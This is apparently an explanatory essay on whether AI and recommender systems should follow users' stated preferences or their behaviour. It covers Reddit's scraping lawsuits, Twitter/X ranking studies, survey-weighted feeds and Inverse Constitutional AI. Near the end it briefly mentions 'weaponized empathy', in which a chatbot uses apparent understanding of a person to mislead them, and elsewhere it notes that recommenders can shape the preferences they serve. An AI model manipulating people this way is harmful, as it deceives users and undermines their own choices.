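Reddit is also ending some free access to its data. It planned to shut down its RSS feeds, which let other software follow new posts, in November 2026 and its older public data service in March 2027. It will keep its existing agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). This may leave paying companies with better access than independent researchers who want to check what those companies' models have learned.

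Reddit has sued companies it accuses of taking posts without permission. It sued Anthropic, alleging that the company used bots to copy posts and train Claude. Its claims include breach of contract and unfair competition. Anthropic argued that this was really a copyright dispute for the federal courts, but a federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to a California state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The ruling did not decide whether Reddit's claims are valid.

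In a second case, Reddit accuses SerpApi, which collects search results, of taking Reddit posts from Google and selling them to the AI search company Perplexity. A judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss most of the case on 31 July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

Reddit argues in the Anthropic case that scraping interferes with its privacy commitments to users. A licence can require a buyer to delete a post when its author does, while a scraper may keep a copy indefinitely. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, objects to the SerpApi case, arguing that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit. If Reddit wins these cases, AI companies will have a stronger reason to ask Reddit for permission, but they still won't have to ask the people who wrote the posts.

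## When words and behaviour conflict, which should a system follow?

When someone clearly asks for less of something, a system should usually follow the request over a guess based on their clicks. Behaviour is more useful for learning tastes that people haven't thought to mention. Sometimes neither words nor behaviour are enough, because the choice affects other people or because both point towards something harmful.

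### The case for following behaviour

It is easy to say in a survey that you want more foreign news, but reading it takes time you could spend on something else. People also give some survey answers to impress others. And they leave many preferences unstated, since few people would think to tell a chatbot that they like bulleted lists.

Behaviour is also much easier to collect. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes how Netflix's early recommendation system relied on star ratings. It was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers of recommendation systems turned to clicks and purchases.

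Ranking by predicted engagement holds people's attention. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In a 2020 experiment, some Facebook and Instagram users got feeds ordered mostly by time. Over the next three months, they spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. More time on a site doesn't prove that people value it, but a feed that ignored behaviour would probably be duller.

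The hard case is someone trying to stop gambling who asks an app to hide betting posts but pauses over every one that gets through. A system that followed behaviour would treat each pause as interest and show them more betting posts.

### The case for following words

A gambler who wants to stop cannot express that through clicks. In words, people can state limits, plans and reasons, and describe things that a system has never offered. They are also more likely to state a preference they endorse when they have had time to think.

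It can also be a mistake to follow only what people say. Suppose a reader asks a news app for foreign affairs and doesn't mention football. For a month they open none of the foreign reports, but read about football every morning and enjoy it. When the app asks again, they give the same answer. They may sincerely wish they followed world events and still not want to give up football. A feed based only on their words would fill up with reports they don't open and leave out the football they enjoy, so the app would do better to point out the conflict and ask about it.

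### The case for norms that suit the system's role

Words and behaviour can sometimes agree and still be a poor guide to what a system should do. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for extreme dieting tips and read every one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the final standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference is a weak basis for predicting what someone would want in a new situation, because it ranks one option above another but leaves out the person's reasons. People construct their preferences from more specific values, such as honesty or health, and sometimes they can't combine these into a ranking. In the paper's example, you choose between a democratic country where you might well be poor and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. You might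 prefer neither without thinking them equally good. A reward model that gave each option a single number would hide this.

Preferences also change over time and differ between contexts, so an instruction to satisfy them doesn't specify which ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system can shape the preferences it is meant to satisfy, as the recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation did.

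Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that each system should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on them. A general-purpose assistant would follow standards for what makes a good assistant. On the history forum, members might agree that the search tool should put reliable answers first and that a weekly humour thread should put the funniest posts first. The search tool would then rank the sourced answer about Rome above the joke, however many upvotes the joke had.

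One objection is that negotiation brings back the original problem, because people negotiate in words and may defend standards that sound respectable but that they wouldn't want to live with. An active minority could also dominate the negotiations, as it can dominate votes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that someone must decide whose judgements count, and they favour methods that seek agreement rather than add up everyone's preferences. But people may never agree on a contested subject, and the company would then probably choose the standard itself.

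The hard case is a grieving person who wants dark jokes from a chatbot when the agreed standard calls for gentle sympathy. They ask for the jokes, enjoy them, and would stand by that choice on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that a good assistant adapts to the person it is helping. That seems right, but to adapt, the assistant would still need to learn from the person's words and behaviour in most everyday matters. Agreed norms seem most useful for setting limits, especially where a system could harm someone.

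### What Twitter users saw and what they said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter, now X. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

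Participants then read both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, they described the emotions it expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If it was political, they also rated how partisan it was and how it made them feel about each side. The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

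| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How warmly readers felt towards their own opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted tweets like these | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted political tweets like these | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. When asked, people only slightly preferred it overall, and they preferred the other feed for political tweets. Both feeds depended on whom people followed, so their choice of accounts alone can't explain the extra anger.

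Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility, and more happiness.

Almost all of the drop in partisanship, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reinforce the views they already hold.

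This differs from what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where people's ratings favoured their own racial or religious group less than the feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect won't remove it.

The researchers avoided the side effect by ranking tweets without hostility towards political opponents first when several tweets had the same score. In effect, this applied a shared norm only where people's own answers left the order open. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores, so the revised feed had much less of this hostility. It also didn't increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

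The re-ranking was exploratory, and nobody used the new feeds in daily life. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them.

### Some behaviour matches people's values better than others

A more recent study of X suggests that it matters which behaviour a system follows. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users about 19 values, including tradition, caring and independence, from a list developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts.

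Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones that X's algorithm promoted tended to go against their values (−0.15). The researchers also looked at how people had responded to posts:

| Behaviour | Correlation with Democrats' values | Correlation with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
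| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to posts to argue with them. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with posts they dislike may be shown more such posts and argue with those too.

They haven't tested that explanation with an experiment, and the evidence on replies is limited. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement. But it shows that "following behaviour" could mean different things. A platform that relied on follows and reposts might contradict people's words much less often than one that relied on replies.

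### Choosing a feed for someone else

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined how young adults make sense of the conflict. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed.

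The researchers counted a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it no more than one coin. They excluded four people who showed no gap and interviewed 20 who showed one, so the study can't show how common the gap is. The study may also make the gap look larger than usual, because participants had to react under time pressure but could take their time dividing their coins.

Participants gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. One said that after liking a single conspiracy post, they were shown many similar ones. In the interviews, participants chose one of three fictional users and built a feed for them from 15 posts. Most put reliable sources near the top, and their feeds were less similar to an engagement ranking than random feeds were.

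These feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement-based one, unlike the stated-preference feeds that Milli and colleagues built. This may be because participants were choosing for someone else, in front of a researcher. People may favour balanced news more for others than for themselves.

Four participants produced something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable. A system that followed only these two participants' choices would have missed what they wanted, and one that followed their words would still have needed a way to judge reliability.

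### Stated interests and actual reading

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared users' stated interests with six months of their clicks in a mobile news app. For 77 per cent of the 698 users, the category they read most was one they had listed as an interest. When Park shuffled the lists so that each user had somebody else's, the figure was still 62 per cent, because many people share the same popular interests.

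The lists were worse at capturing the rest of what people read. Park compared each user's stated interests with the three categories they clicked on most, dividing the number of categories in both lists by the number in at least one. If someone lists politics, business and technology but mostly reads politics, crime and celebrity news, the two lists share one category out of five, an overlap of 0.2. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled lists. A separate comparison of all of people's clicks with the weights in their profiles gave a similarity of 0.45, where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means nothing in common.

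Some of the mismatch comes from limited click data. Among people with at least ten clicks, the average overlap was 0.31. The app's layout also influenced what people read, as about 65 per cent of clicks came from headline sections. Someone who opens the day's biggest crime story from the front page may not have a lasting interest in crime. The clicks therefore can't prove the stated interests wrong, but an app that used only stated interests would miss much of what people read.

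### Adding surveys and quality ratings to engagement

Platforms can combine words and behaviour in a single ranking. Cunningham and colleagues describe how some platforms show a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" to a random sample of users. They train a model on the answers, and it predicts what other users would say about other posts. A simple version of the ranking is:

score = predicted engagement + w × predicted survey answer

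Suppose an angry post has a predicted engagement of 0.30 and a predicted survey answer of 0.2, while a careful report has 0.15 and 0.6. If w, the weight on the survey answer, is 0, the angry post ranks first. If w is 0.5, the report ranks first, with a score of 0.45 to the post's 0.40.

Surveying a random sample of users helps because the most active users don't get extra influence, but predictions of people's survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was associated with people continuing to use the site, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in early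 2024.

The results also depend on the question, because people may answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could try different wordings until it found an innocuous question that justified a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because its answers matched other measures of misinformation.

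Asking people about every post would also be tiring. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) instead uses a questionnaire about Schwartz's 19 values to decide how to rank each person's feed. In one of its experiments, 141 people tried to tell which of two feeds software had ranked by a particular value. This tested whether people could recognise the value in a feed, not whether the feed was better for them.

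Platforms also use quality ratings, which give a post the same score for every reader. Using them can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality measures, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. In these cases the apparent conflict was partly between short-term and long-term behaviour, so a platform that waited longer would have reached a different conclusion.

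Platforms can let people adjust their own feeds, but on most of them only a few per cent of users touch the controls, apart from following accounts, so it is hard to know what the others want. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default.

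### Putting inferred preferences into words

A system could also describe what it has inferred and let people correct it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a way to turn preference pairs into a short list of written principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and a language model uses them to judge responses. The inverse method has five steps:

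1. A language model reads each pair, sees which response the person chose, and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For each pair, it decides which response the principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant.
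5. Software discards principles that don't help to predict people's choices, along with any that are relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the others by correct predictions minus incorrect ones and keeps the best.

Here is how steps 4 and 5 might work on 100 pairs of forum replies, with invented numbers:

| Principle | Correct | Incorrect | Not relevant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
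| Choose the funnier reply | 45 | 15 | 40 | Kept, with a net score of 30 |
| Choose the ruder reply | 10 | 20 | 70 | Discarded, because it predicts badly |
| Choose the reply that cites a source | 7 | 1 | 92 | Discarded, because it is rarely relevant |

The last row shows a weakness in the method. Members usually chose the sourced reply when only one reply had a source, but such pairs were too rare for the method to keep the principle. It could also miss a concern about safety if few pairs involve danger.

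Another model tests the list by judging new pairs using only its principles. Findeis and colleagues first created artificial choices from simple rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the method often recovered principles close to those rules. They then generated a list from 65 pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared. GPT-4o predicted people's choices on 65 new pairs about as well with this list as without it, probably because its judgments already reflected most of their preferences.

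A harder version of the test reversed all the choices, so that the worse response counted as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 66 per cent of the reversed choices when it had a list and 27 per cent when it didn't, so the list contained information about the choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than guessing, so the method needs a model that can follow principles it wouldn't normally apply.

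An editable list of principles makes odd preferences easier to spot. If one principle is "choose the reply that agrees with the user", people can delete it before a model uses the list to judge more responses. Movva and colleagues had to rely on their own judgement when they reversed votes for unsafe answers, but such a list would let the voters make that decision.

Findeis and colleagues warn that any list of principles loses information and that other lists could explain the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a list can predict someone's choices well without describing what they value. "Choose the longer reply" and "choose the more thorough reply" might predict almost the same votes, but they would lead a chatbot to write very different answers.

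### Showing people an account of their values

Before people can correct an account of their values, they have to be able to judge it. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied how people do this with a set of exercises called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, or VAPT. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month, exchanging about 159 messages each on average. In a two-hour interview, each participant then judged three things:

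- a map of the topics they had discussed, with evidence from their chats
- the AI's attempts to answer questions as they would
- its explanations of what it had concluded about their values

The AI also predicted participants' answers to a 57-item questionnaire about Schwartz's values. Its predictions matched their answers moderately well overall, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants liked seeing themselves from the outside and discovering new connections. They objected when the AI gave too much weight to passing remarks, missed cultural nuances or relied on stereotypes. They were most likely to accept its imitations when the wording was as strong as their own would have been.

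By the end of the exercise, 13 of the 20 people were convinced that AI can understand human values. This measures how persuasive the exercise was, not how accurate the AI was. In one example, the AI concluded that someone hadn't voted, partly because they had complained of being bored at work on election day. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on such explanations. They also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot could use its apparent understanding to mislead people.

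### What correction cannot fix

People can accept a wrong account of themselves. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave students identical personality profiles that each believed had been written for them individually. On average, they rated the profiles above 4 out of 5 for accuracy. In experiments on choice blindness, people explained choices they had never made, so they may also accept a plausible reason for a vote that had nothing to do with why they cast it.

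People may also reject true explanations of their choices. If a system tells someone that they tend to choose longer answers, they might reply, "That isn't why I chose them." They could be mistaken about their past reasons. A developer could test this by offering them pairs of answers that differ in length but contain the same information.

They might instead reply, "Don't give me long answers just because I pick them." This is an instruction about the future, and it can be a good one even if they don't know why they made their earlier choices. Systems should treat the two replies differently, because people can speak with more authority about what they want from now on than about what caused their past behaviour.

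Some influences never appear in the account. If neither the model nor the user detects that people favour whichever answer appears first, nobody can correct for it. Corrections also have no effect if the developer keeps training the model on the original choices.

Researchers could ask people to pick out a system's account of their own values from a set that includes accounts of other people, to test whether their approval of it is informative. They would need to remove names, events and other identifying details, leaving only the claims about values. If people did no better than chance, a developer would have little reason to treat their approval as a check on what the system had inferred.
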